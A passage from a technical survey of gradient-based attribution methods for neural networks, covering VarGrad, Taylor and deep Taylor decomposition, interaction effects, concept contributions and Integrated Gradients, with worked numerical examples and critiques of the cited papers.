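Seo and colleagues' further claim that VarGrad is not related to the saliency map is too strong, because gradient and curvature are often linked within a given model. Logistic regression, for example, applies the squashing function S(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) to a weighted sum w·x. The noisy gradient for feature i is wᵢ S′(w·(x + ε)), so its variance is wᵢ² times a factor shared by all features. The plain gradient is wᵢ times another shared factor, so VarGrad ranks the features exactly as the absolute gradient does. This example fits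 Seo and colleagues' definition of the score, which includes a squashing function. For sin(kx) the relation is reversed, because light noise makes the slope vary most at points where the noise-free slope is zero.

Their second theorem also omits some covariances. The variance of a sum contains the variance of each term and the covariance of each pair of terms. Seo and colleagues include the pairs with one odd and one even power of the noise, whose covariances are all zero, but omit pairs in which both powers are odd or both are even, whose covariances can be nonzero. For example, ε and ε³ have covariance 3σ⁴. With l = 2 this pair falls into the remainder, but from l = 4 onward it is missing from the formula.

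Omitting the covariances can cause a large error. Suppose the gradient is sin(x) and x = 0, so that the noisy gradient is ε − ε³/6 + … and its exact variance is (1 − exp(−2σ²))/2. At σ = 0.5, the exact variance is 0.197, while the first term gives σ² = 0.25. The missing covariance contributes −σ⁴, which lowers the estimate to 0.188. The published formula omits it and adds the variance of the cubic term instead, which gives 0.257. Adding more terms cannot lower this estimate, because they are all zero or positive here. The omission does not affect the first term or the observation that the plain gradient drops out, since the missing covariances contain only higher derivatives.

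Replacing the powers of ε with Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials whose covariances under Gaussian noise are zero, removes the problem. The result is

VarGradᵢ = Σₘ (σ²ᵐ/m!) ‖∇ᵐgᵢ(x)‖², with m = 1, 2, 3, …

Here gᵢ is entry i of the expected SmoothGrad map, and ‖∇ᵐgᵢ‖² is the sum of the squares of all partial derivatives of gᵢ of order m. The formula is exact whenever the noisy gradients have finite variance. It uses derivatives of the smoothed score, which exist even if the original score has kinks. The first term is σ² times the sum of the squared entries in row i of the Hessian that SmoothHess estimates. In the sine example at σ = 0.5, this term alone gives 0.195, close to the exact 0.197.

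The formula also covers ReLU networks. For the single ReLU at x = 0.1 with σ = 0.2, the original series gives a VarGrad of zero because the Hessian is zero on both sides of the kink. The true variance is 0.69 × 0.31 ≈ 0.213, and the first term of the corrected formula accounts for 0.124 of it. All of this variance comes from noisy copies that cross the kink. For the pre-softmax score of a ReLU network, VarGrad therefore measures how often the noise moves a copy into another linear region and how much the gradient differs there.

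## When can a Taylor expansion divide a prediction among its features?

A gradient map shows sensitivities. Expanding the class score itself around a reference point gives contributions instead. First-order Taylor attribution does this by choosing a reference point x₀ and giving each feature its own linear term:

aᵢ = ∂f(x₀)/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ).

These attributions add up to f(x) − f(x₀) minus the remainder. With x₀ as the baseline, they satisfy completeness exactly when the remainder is zero. By the bound from the first section, a gradient with Lipschitz constant M keeps the remainder to at most

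(M/2)‖x − x₀‖².

Along the straight line from x₀ to x, the gradient has changed by at most Mt‖x − x₀‖ after a fraction t of the way. The error in the score therefore grows at a rate of at most Mt‖x − x₀‖², and integrating from t = 0 to 1 bounds the total error by ½M‖x − x₀‖².

The squared distance makes the bound weak for images. If all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image differ from a black baseline by 0.5, the squared distance is 37,632. The bound then guarantees an error below 0.01 only if M is less than about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

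### A product of two features

The score f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ shows what can go wrong. At the input (2, 3), its value is 6. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), so M = 1.

At the origin the gradient is (0, 0), so expanding there gives both features an attribution of 0 and leaves the entire score of 6 unexplained. The error bound is 6.5, since the squared distance is 13.

A closer reference point reduces the error, but the expansion then divides less of the score among the features. Expanding at (1.9, 2.9) gives attributions of 0.29 and 0.19, whose sum is within 0.01 of the 0.49 change in score. The other 5.51 is the score at the reference point, which the expansion doesn't attribute to either feature.

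Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient at the input by the corresponding feature's value. Here it gives 3 · 2 = 6 and 2 · 3 = 6, a sum of 12. This is also a first-order expansion, but it starts at the input and estimates the score at the origin. Its error is 6, and the same bound of 6.5 applies. Replacing the gradient with the expected SmoothGrad map doesn't change these values, because the noise average of (x₂, x₁) is still (3, 2).

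The second-order expansion at the origin is exact. Its only nonzero term is x₁x₂ = 6, which involves both features. Dividing it equally gives 3 and 3, but 2 and 4 would also satisfy completeness, so the user has to add a rule for dividing the term.

### Gradient times input in ReLU networks

For ReLU networks without biases, gradient times input satisfies completeness exactly. Doubling the input of such a network doubles every internal value and leaves each unit on or off as before. The score therefore satisfies f(αx) = αf(x) for every positive α. Differentiating both sides with respect to α at α = 1 gives

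∇f(x)·x = f(x).

The score 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂ from the first section has no biases. At (0.51, 0.50), gradient times input gives 1.02 and −0.50, which add up to the score of 0.52. At (0.49, 0.50), it gives 0 and 0.50, which add up to the score of 0.50. Yet the attribution of x₁ falls from 1.02 to 0 between these nearly identical inputs, so completeness does not prevent instability.

With biases, the score inside a linear region is w·x + c, and gradient times input leaves out the constant c. For example, max(0, x − 1) equals 2 at x = 3, but gradient times input gives 3. Because c changes from region to region, no single correction works for all inputs.

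As the first section explained, the quadratic bound fails for a ReLU network once the line from x₀ to x crosses a border between regions. The bound does hold for the smoothed score. If the slope of f never exceeds G, the smoothed score's gradient has Lipschitz constant 0.80G/σ, so the remainder is at most 0.40(G/σ)‖x − x₀‖². But the limit on the slope already implies that the remainder is at most 2G‖x − x₀‖. The quadratic bound is tighter only when x is within about 5σ of x₀, while a typical noise vector for a 224 × 224 colour image is about 388σ long.

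### Root points

A root point is a reference point x̃ where the score is zero. A Taylor expansion around a root point has a constant term of zero, so the features' terms add up to the whole score, apart from the remainder. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes a good root point as a similar image without the detected object. For a photograph of a building, it might be the same photograph with only the building blurred.

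They ask for attributions that add up to the score and are never negative. Many different attributions meet both conditions, including one that gives every pixel an equal share and one that gives the whole score to the first pixel.

The choice of root can change the explanation completely. For example, the score x₁x₂ is zero along both axes, so every point on them is a root. For the input (2, 3), the nearest root is (0, 3), where the gradient is (3, 0), so x₁ receives 6 and x₂ receives 0. Expanding at the root (2, 0) reverses these attributions. In both cases the attributions sum to the full score of 6, but expanding at the origin gives both features 0.

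Montavon and colleagues propose using the nearest root because it changes the input least. They also assume that the score is never negative, so every root is a minimum of the score. If the score is differentiable at a root inside the input space, its gradient there is zero, and so are all the attributions. A ReLU avoids this problem because its root can lie on the kink, where the user can take the slope from the active side. In their experiments with the nearest root, Montavon and colleagues used the nearest point where the score fell below a tenth of its original value.

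Finding the nearest root of a deep network also requires a slow search that may fail. Even a successful search may return an image that differs imperceptibly from the original. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, list this among the reasons for expanding one layer at a time.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition sets the output unit's relevance to the class score, then passes relevance backwards. At each layer, it takes a Taylor expansion of each unit's relevance as a function of the layer below. Montavon and colleagues derive the rules for a network whose hidden units are hⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ), where no bias bⱼ is positive, and whose score is the sum of the hidden units.

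1. Expand the score in the hidden units. Their values can't be negative, so their sum is zero only if all of them are zero. With this root and a slope of 1, each unit receives its own activation as relevance, Rⱼ = hⱼ.
2. For each active unit, choose a direction v and move from x to x̃ = x − tv, where the unit's weighted sum reaches zero. This happens at t = Rⱼ/Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ.
3. Multiply the weight of each feature by its distance from the root. Feature i receives wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) = Rⱼ · vᵢwᵢⱼ/Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ.
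4. Add up what each feature receives from all hidden units.

The z⁺-rule sets vᵢ = xᵢ where the weight is positive and vᵢ = 0 elsewhere. Inserting this direction gives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺,

where w⁺ is the positive part of a weight. The rule suits layers whose inputs are themselves ReLU outputs, because its root never has negative values. It is the same as LRP-β with β = 0 from the section on convergence.

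Other directions give other rules. The table applies four of these rules to the unit max(0, 3x₁ − 4x₂) at the input (2, 1), where its output is 2. The zᴮ-rule uses the smallest and largest values that a feature can take, here 0 and 2.

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | (2, 1), the input | (0, 0) | 6 | −4 |
| z⁺-rule | (2, 0) | (1.33, 1) | 2 | 0 |
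| w²-rule (nearest root) | (3, −4), the weights | (1.76, 1.32) | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| zᴮ-rule | (2, −1) | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0.8 |

All four expansions are exact, and each pair of attributions adds up to 2. The attribution to x₂, whose weight is negative, depends on the reference value. The z-rule uses a reference value of 0, and x₂'s value of 1 lowers the output relative to that. The w²-rule uses 1.32 and assigns x₂ most of the relevance, because a value of 1 lowers the output less than 1.32 would. In a network with many units, each unit has its own root, so a feature's total relevance combines comparisons with many reference points.

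Deeper networks need an additional approximation, because the relevance of a unit in a middle layer depends on everything above it. Montavon and colleagues write this relevance as the unit's activation times a factor from the upper layers, and treat the factor as constant. They can then use the z⁺-rule in every layer except the first, where the zᴮ-rule or w²-rule handles pixel values. They also tried training a small model to predict each unit's relevance, which preserves total relevance only up to the model's fitting error.

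The first experiment used pairs of MNIST digits. A network with 400 hidden units learned to output 100 if the image contained a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distractor from 4 to 9, and 0 if there was no digit to detect. Squared gradients put considerable relevance on the image border, which contains no information. Expanding the whole score near its closest root lost a large fraction of the total relevance. The w²-rule and the zᴮ-rule preserved the total, and the zᴮ-rule gave the most complete maps. However, both rules divide each unit's relevance into fractions that add up to one, so preserving the total does not show that the relevance went to the right pixels.

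Montavon and colleagues then applied the z⁺-rule and zᴮ-rule to CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two large networks for ImageNet photographs, and judged the maps by eye. The maps covered whole objects and ignored distractions such as the grass behind a motorcycle, but for sheep and a scooter on confusing backgrounds, some of the relevance went to the surroundings. They found that older LRP rules produced sharper maps with very little relevance on irrelevant areas, but that the best settings for those rules differed between networks.

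### The critique of the root points

Sixt and Landgraf argue that Taylor's theorem does not support this freedom in choosing roots. For a ReLU network, they require the root to lie in the same linear region as the input, because the gradient may be completely different elsewhere. They first show that expanding layer by layer cannot enlarge the admissible region, since the root for each layer must stay within the linear region of the network above it. These regions can be tiny in a deep network, so the layerwise method does not make distant roots admissible.

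This condition is stricter than necessary when each unit has its own root. Take the score max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) at x = 3, where it equals 5. The linear region containing this point is x > 1, which excludes the first unit's root at 0. Expanding the first unit from its root is still exact and gives 3, and expanding the second from its own root at 1 gives 2. These add up to the whole score, while a single expansion of the score at x = 0 gives only 3. The objection is more serious in deeper networks, because a unit's relevance depends on the layers above it, and moving to the root may change the factor that Montavon and colleagues treat as constant.

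Sixt and Landgraf next examine what different roots imply. If the roots stay fixed while the input moves within its region, the relevance becomes

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃),

where ⊙ multiplies the entries feature by feature. With a root at zero that has no relevance of its own, this is gradient times input. The layerwise calculation then offers no protection against noisy gradients, although avoiding them was one reason for introducing it.

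If the roots depend on the input, their derivatives also affect the relevance in lower layers. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation. Even for a single unit, if all its weights are nonzero, some root produces any chosen attributions rᵢ that add up to the unit's relevance Rⱼ. This root has coordinates x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − rᵢ/wᵢⱼ. For the unit in the table, the root (1.67, 1.25) gives each feature an attribution of 1. Restricting the inputs to valid values excludes some roots but usually leaves many.

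They tested the roots behind four common rules on a randomly initialised network with ten inputs and three layers of ten units, using 1,000 random inputs. For every rule, some roots had a different gradient from the input and therefore lay in another linear region. Under one rule, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, and 13.85% gave exactly the same network output. Roots that give the same output as the input cannot explain the output's value.

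The experiment on a single small network is enough to establish that the rules can violate the proposed condition. It gives less evidence about the size of the resulting error, because a root outside the network's linear region can still give an exact expansion of its own unit, as the two-unit example shows. The test may also miss violations, since points in different regions can have equal gradients.

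A more practical objection to the z⁺-rule is that its maps can remain the same after the last layer of the network is randomised, as Sixt and colleagues showed in earlier work. The rule passes relevance down by multiplying it with matrices that have no negative entries, and products of many such matrices tend to map every starting vector to the same pattern. For example, if each unit in a two-unit layer passes two thirds of its relevance to one unit below and one third to the other, the matrix can have rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). After five such layers, (1, 0) becomes (0.502, 0.498) and (0, 1) becomes (0.498, 0.502), so the map retains almost no information about which output the user wanted to explain. This may also contribute to the fast convergence of noise-averaged LRP maps with β = 0, since fluctuations in the upper layers hardly reach the pixels.

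The CLEVR-XAI study seemed to contradict this objection. In its tests, which used questions about images of simple objects, the z⁺-rule was particularly good at highlighting the objects each question was about. Its researchers suggested that the loss of information might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup with a network that reached 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. The maps looked the same when they explained a wrong answer from the same category, such as sphere instead of cube, but changed clearly when the network was given a different question.

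Sixt and Landgraf attribute this difference to the architecture, which combines the question with every pair of image positions before the final layers. A new question therefore changes the activations that the rule uses, even if the rule ignores the final layers. The maps can thus highlight the correct object without explaining why the network chose one answer over another. Fine-tuning only the final layers for a new task would leave the maps unchanged.

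Using the z⁺-rule in convolutional layers and the z-rule in fully connected layers partly solves the problem, because the maps then respond to the chosen class. According to Sixt and Landgraf, these maps are still insensitive to the later convolutional layers. If the last convolutional output is an 8 × 8 grid, the upper layers can only brighten or darken a fixed map within the cells of that grid.

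### Independent and interaction terms

Instead of searching for a better root, Deng and colleagues keep the higher-order terms and ask how each attribution method divides them. They expand the score at a baseline b and sort the terms by the features they contain. All terms that contain only feature i form its independent effect ψ(i). All terms that contain exactly the features in a set S form the interaction effect J(S). The score is then

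f(x) = f(b) + Σᵢ ψ(i) + Σ_S J(S),

where S runs over all sets of at least two features. Deng and colleagues rewrite fourteen methods as weighted sums of these effects. The methods include Grad-CAM, several kinds of occlusion, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and Integrated Gradients.

For example, the score 5x₁ + x₁²x₂ equals 22 at (2, 3). With a baseline of zero, x₁ has an independent effect of 10, x₂ has none, and their interaction effect is 12. In the table, occlusion resets one feature to the baseline and records the fall in the score. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding a feature over all orders in which the features could be added.

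| Method | Division of the interaction effect | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order expansion at the baseline | Left out | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | Twice to x₁, once to x₂ | 34 | 12 | 46 |
| Occlusion | Once to each feature | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| Shapley value | Half to each feature | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Integrated Gradients | Two thirds to x₁, one third to x₂ | 18 | 4 | 22 |

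Integrated Gradients divides the effect in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ receives twice as much as x₂. The Shapley value ignores the exponents.

The entry for gradient times input differs from the account by Deng and colleagues, who say the method assigns each feature only its first-order independent effect. They define that effect using derivatives at the baseline, but gradient times input uses derivatives at the input. With a baseline of zero, differentiating a term with respect to xᵢ and multiplying by xᵢ returns the term multiplied by the exponent of xᵢ. The method therefore includes interactions and counts them more than once.

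Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful division:

- A feature receives its whole independent effect, and no other feature receives any of it.
- Only the features involved in an interaction share its effect.
- The shares of an interaction add up to the whole effect.

They later also require the expansion to have a small remainder. In the table, only the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients satisfy all three principles. Deng and colleagues also find that these two methods satisfy the principles, as does DeepLIFT Rescale, which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network. They find that deep Taylor decomposition violates the second principle because it gives features with positive contributions part of the interactions among features with negative ones. But the principles don't determine whether 16 and 6 or 18 and 4 is the better explanation. That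 depends on whether a feature deserves more credit for appearing with a higher exponent.

Deng and colleagues tested the formulas on two kinds of model trained on MNIST, comparing the predicted attributions with those that seven of the methods produced. They kept only terms up to second order. For the second-order polynomial models, the relative error was at most 0.16%, which they attribute to numerical integration. For a three-layer network with sigmoid activations, the error was zero for gradient times input and between 0.82% and 2.69% for the other six methods.

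The test is easier than a typical use of these methods because Deng and colleagues generated the baseline by adding Gaussian noise to the input, and a truncated expansion is most accurate over short distances. A black baseline could make the omitted terms much larger. The zero error for gradient times input is uninformative because the derived formula is the same as the method's own. The test also left out methods that pass attributions backwards layer by layer, including deep Taylor decomposition, because the theorems for those methods mainly describe single layers.

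Deng and colleagues left ReLU networks out of the test. Replacing ReLU with softplus, as described in the previous section, works only if the Taylor series converges. For a softplus unit with β = 10, the series around the unit's threshold converges only for weighted sums within about 0.31 of zero.

Part of the framework does not need a Taylor series. Deng and colleagues prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that uses only scores with some features reset to the baseline. For two features it is

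J = f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, x₂) + f(b₁, b₂).

This formula works for any score, so the descriptions of occlusion and the Shapley value also hold for ReLU networks. The description of Integrated Gradients still depends on the Taylor series because it uses the exponents of the terms.

For ReLU networks, the two definitions of an interaction can give different results. The unit max(0, 3x₁ − 4x₂) is linear around the input (2, 1), so a Taylor expansion there gives contributions of 6 from x₁ and −4 from x₂, with no interaction. Resetting features to zero gives x₁ an independent effect of 6, x₂ an effect of 0, and the pair an interaction effect of −4. The second calculation captures the kink, because x₂ can lower the output only when x₁ has raised it above zero.

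### Contributions of concepts

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, apply the quadratic bound to concepts, such as textures or object parts, instead of pixels. An encoder computes concept values from the network's internal representation, and a decoder uses them to rebuild that representation. The rest of the network then computes a score. If γ is the function from concept values to this score, there are three ways to measure a concept's contribution:

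- Insertion adds the concept to a baseline where all concepts are zero.
- Occlusion removes it from the full set of concepts.
- Gradient times input multiplies its value by the derivative of γ.

If γ is affine, all three give the same contributions, which add up exactly to the rebuilt score minus the baseline score. If γ is curved but its gradient has Lipschitz constant M, the sum for a single input is off by at most M‖C‖², where C is the list of concept values. Half of this bound covers the error from replacing γ with a linear function, and the other half covers the errors for the individual concepts, whose squared lengths add up to ‖C‖².

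For the product γ = v₁v₂ at (2, 3), the bound is 13, and each of the three rules has an error of 6. The contributions from gradient times input are exactly the terms of the linear function, so the second half of its error is zero and its bound can be halved to 6.5.

These bounds apply to the rebuilt score. If the decoder loses information, the contributions can sum exactly to the rebuilt score but still differ from the network's original score. Kůr and colleagues bound this difference by the reconstruction error times the Lipschitz constant of the remaining network.

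The test of the bounds used an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. With four kinds of affine decoder, the contributions added up to the rebuilt score apart from rounding errors. With a nonlinear decoder, the combined bound on both errors was between 1,726 and 2,749, but the sum of the contributions differed from the rebuilt score by only 0.06 to 0.25 for gradient times input, 0.78 to 3.49 for insertion and 0.87 to 4.46 for occlusion.

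The nonlinear decoder contains ReLUs, so no finite M holds across a kink. Kůr and colleagues estimated M by sampling, and their bound varied by up to 40% between random seeds. Finer sampling could raise the estimate without limit, because the gradient can change by a fixed amount between two points that are arbitrarily close. The small error of gradient times input probably arises instead because the network after this decoder is affine, which makes γ piecewise linear. Gradient times input is exact for such functions apart from the effect of biases.

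### Second-order attribution for tokens

In a language model, the features are tokens, or pieces of text, and each enters the network as a vector. Let dᵢ be the difference between token i's vector and its baseline, and let d contain these differences for all tokens. Expanding the score at the actual text and estimating the score at the baseline gives

f(x) − f(b) ≈ ∇f(x)·d − ½ dᵀH(x)d.

The Hessian H contains a block for each pair of tokens. Dividing every joint term equally between its two tokens gives token i the attribution

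aᵢ = gᵢ·dᵢ − ½ dᵢ·(Hd)ᵢ,

where gᵢ is the part of the gradient that belongs to the token. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), this corrects the contributions of 6 and 6 from gradient times input to 3 and 3. Automatic differentiation can compute the product Hd without storing the whole Hessian, so the method remains feasible for long texts.

If the Hessian is Lipschitz with constant K, the error in the sum is at most (K/6)‖d‖³. Because this bound grows with the cube of the distance, it is tighter than the first-order bound near the baseline but can be much looser far from it. It also requires third-order smoothness, which ReLU layers lack. In a pure ReLU network, the Hessian is zero inside each linear region, so the second-order correction disappears and the method reduces to gradient times input. A transformer with ReLU layers still has curvature from its attention layers, but its Hessian omits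 the jumps in the gradient caused by the ReLUs.

Smooth activations remove the jumps, but they don't guarantee a useful value of K. Attention multiplies vectors from different tokens, so its derivatives can grow with the length of those vectors, and K may be finite only on a bounded set of inputs. The bound also depends on how the network behaves along the straight line to the baseline, which passes through vectors that don't correspond to any token.

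## What changes when gradients are averaged along a path instead of around the input?

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input, whereas SmoothGrad averages it over random points around the input. Because the path starts at the baseline and ends at the input, the Integrated Gradients attributions add up exactly to the change in score between the two. But the path covers only one direction, so its average can keep fluctuations that noise averaging would remove.

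### Definition and completeness

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define the attribution of feature i relative to a baseline x′ as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt,

where t is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the score at fraction t.

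1. By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) times the derivative for feature i at that point.
2. Integrating this sum from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the sum of all attributions.
3. The integral of g′ is also g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).

The method leaves no Taylor remainder because it uses the gradient at every point of the line instead of extrapolating from a single one. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3) with a baseline of zero, it attributes 3 to each input. Like Stein's lemma, the derivation holds for ReLU networks but not for scores with jumps.

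Averaging gradients over noise generally lacks completeness, meaning that the attributions don't add up to the change in the score between the baseline x′ and the input x. The expected SmoothGrad map is the gradient of the smoothed score at one point, so multiplying it by x − x′ gives a first-order approximation of the change in that score and leaves a remainder. Integrating the smoothed gradient along the line from x′ to x would remove the remainder, but the attributions would then add up to the change in the smoothed score instead of the original one.

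### The saturation example

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, although the feature is responsible for the entire score. On the line from the baseline 0 to the input 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

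SmoothGrad can detect the slope only if some of its noisy copies fall below x = 1. With σ = 0.4, which is 20% of the range from 0 to 2, only 0.6% of them do. The average gradient is then 0.006, and multiplying it by 2 gives 0.012. Even with σ = 1, the product is only 0.32.

### Fluctuations across the path

Path averaging limits the effect of rapid ripples along the path. With a single feature, the exact attribution equals the change in score, so the ripple 0.01·sin(1000x) from the first section can contribute at most 0.02, however steep it is.

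Averaging along a path does not remove ripples that run across it. Take the score x₁ + x₂ + 0.01·sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). On the straight line between them, x₁ − x₂ is always zero, so the gradient is (11, −9) at every point and the exact attributions are 11 and −9. They add up to the correct change of 2, but almost all of their size comes from a ripple that never shifts the score by more than 0.01. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.01 averages over both directions and returns practically (1, 1).

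Averaging gradients along a path varies the image in only one of many thousands of possible directions. This may be why Integrated Gradients maps often remain speckled, and why Smilkov and colleagues found them more coherent after adding noise averaging.

### Numerical error

For most networks, software has to approximate the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and average the gradients at the right endpoint of each:

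IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, with k running from 1 to m.

In the saturation example, 5 steps place the points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The first two gradients are 1 and the others are 0, so the attribution is 2 · 2/5 = 0.8. With 50 steps, 24 points lie below 1 and the 25th falls on the kink. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU to 0 there, so the attribution is 2 · 24/50 = 0.96.

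The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the computed attributions over all features and the actual change in score. Exact attributions have no gap, so the gap equals the error in the computed sum.

If the gradient along the path is Lipschitz with constant L and the path has length D, the error of this sum is at most

LD²/(2m),

a bound that Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) state in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*. Within a step, g′ differs from its value at the right endpoint by at most LD² times the remaining distance in t. Integrating over a step of width 1/m gives at most LD²/(2m²), and there are m steps. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the bound is 6.5/m and the actual error 6/m.

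With one step and a baseline of zero, the sum reduces to gradient times input, as Cui and Fan (2026) point out in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. The bound then matches the quadratic Taylor bound from the previous section. Using m steps divides this bound only by m. For the previous section's 224 × 224 image with a black baseline, even 300 steps guarantee an error under 0.01 only if L is below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

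ReLU kinks violate the assumption behind this bound, as they do for the Taylor bound. The error is then at most V/m, where V is the sum of the absolute changes in g′ along the line, so the bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/m. In the saturation example, g′ falls once from 2 to 0, so V is 2. The bound is 0.4 for 5 steps and 0.04 for 50, and the actual errors are 0.2 and 0.04. In a deep network, the line may cross many borders between linear regions, which can make V very large.

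The sum along the path also needs many steps when the score has rapid ripples. For 0.01·sin(1000x) between 0 and 1, the exact attribution is 0.008, but a 50-step sum gives 0.084. The numerical error is several times larger than any change the ripple could make to the score.

Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They recommend checking the gap and adding steps if it is too large.

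Another option is to design the network so that the path integral can be computed exactly. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this for graph networks in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. They replace each ReLU with the polynomial z + θz², where θ is learned, and replace normalisation with a simple rescaling. After B such blocks, the score before the softmax is a polynomial of degree at most 2ᴮ in the input. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard integration rule, then gives the exact integral from 2ᴮ⁻¹ points on the path, or four points for three blocks. On five graph benchmarks, they report competitive predictions and higher attribution fidelity than the methods they compared. However, the guarantee does not apply to existing ReLU networks, and the number of points doubles with each added block.

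### What a zero gap leaves open

A small completeness gap doesn't prove that each attribution is accurate, because errors in different features can cancel. Let the score be h(x₁) − h(x₂), where h is the saturating function from above. The score is zero at both the input (2, 2) and the baseline (0, 0).

| Steps | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
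| 50 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0 |
| Exact | 1 | −1 | 0 |

With a single step, both features look irrelevant and the gap is still zero. Comparing individual attributions at different step counts is a better check, since the change from 0.8 to 0.96 reveals the error. This check can also fail, because two steps give zero for both features as well, with one point on the kink and the other on the plateau.

Cui and Fan nevertheless propose the gap as the measure of an explanation's quality. They object to tests that compare maps with human judgement, because the model may rely on different features than people do. They also object to tests that remove features, because removal disrupts the relations among features. To demonstrate their approach, they applied Integrated Gradients to internal features of DETR, an object detector, using 1,194 photographs. They used 256 steps, or 2,000 where the relative error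 exceeded 0.5.

For the class probability, the reported error was 0.27 with features from the network's first stage and 0.03 with features from a later stage. The first error is large for a probability, so hundreds of steps may not be enough. ODAM, which multiplies features by their gradients and so takes a single step, had an error of 0.98. For VGG, a simpler network, the class score errors on 5,000 ImageNet images ranged, depending on the layer, from 0.08 to 0.18 with 256 steps and from 0.87 to 9.28 with one step.

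These tests confirm that many steps approximate an integral better than one step does, but they can't be used to determine whether the maps highlight the right features. A map that gave every pixel an equal share of the change in score would also have a gap of zero.

Even with exact integration, different paths between the same endpoints can give different attributions, because every continuous path satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. On the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller value and receives the whole score of 1. On a path that raises x₁ first and then x₂, x₂ receives the whole score. The Shapley value averages over both orders and assigns ½ to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result "somewhat subjective".

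They defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry. Two features should receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the score and they have equal values at both the input and the baseline. They present Integrated Gradients as the only path method that guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove four replacements, each showing that Integrated Gradients is the only method in a class of attribution methods that meets a different set of requirements.

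Symmetry can also fail in practice if the line runs along a kink. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), the two features are equal on the whole line from zero. If software sets the ReLU's slope at the kink to 0, x₁ gets all the credit in a network that computes the minimum as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂), and x₂ gets all the credit in a network that computes it as x₂ − max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both networks represent the same function and have a gap of zero. Replacing the ReLU with softplus gives ½ to each feature in both networks. This fits another result of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, which connects the attributions of ReLU networks with those of their softplus approximations.

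### The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline changes what the attributions explain. In the saturation example at x = 2, the attribution is 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1. All three are exact, because each equals the rise in score from its baseline to the input. A feature with the same value at the input and the baseline always receives zero attribution, so a black baseline hides black pixels, just as multiplying the gradient by the input does.

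Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the input's score. They also say it should contain no signal. If the baseline were an image of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change that made its score for "elephant" zero, the attributions would partly describe the microscope. They suggest a black image for photographs and a vector of zeros for each word in a text.

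They applied the method with such baselines to two image networks, two text networks and a chemistry network. They judged most results by eye, but some attributions exposed faults. A question classifier used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In the chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led them to discover that the architecture didn't fully combine atom and bond information.

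Cui and Fan reject the requirement that the baseline have a near-zero score. A detector such as DETR outputs box coordinates and class scores even for a black image, and it is practically impossible to find an input that brings all of these outputs to zero. They argue that the user should choose the baseline based on the input alone and accept whatever output it produces. The attributions then explain the difference between the baseline's output and the input's. Any image can be the baseline, including another photograph the user wants to compare with the input.

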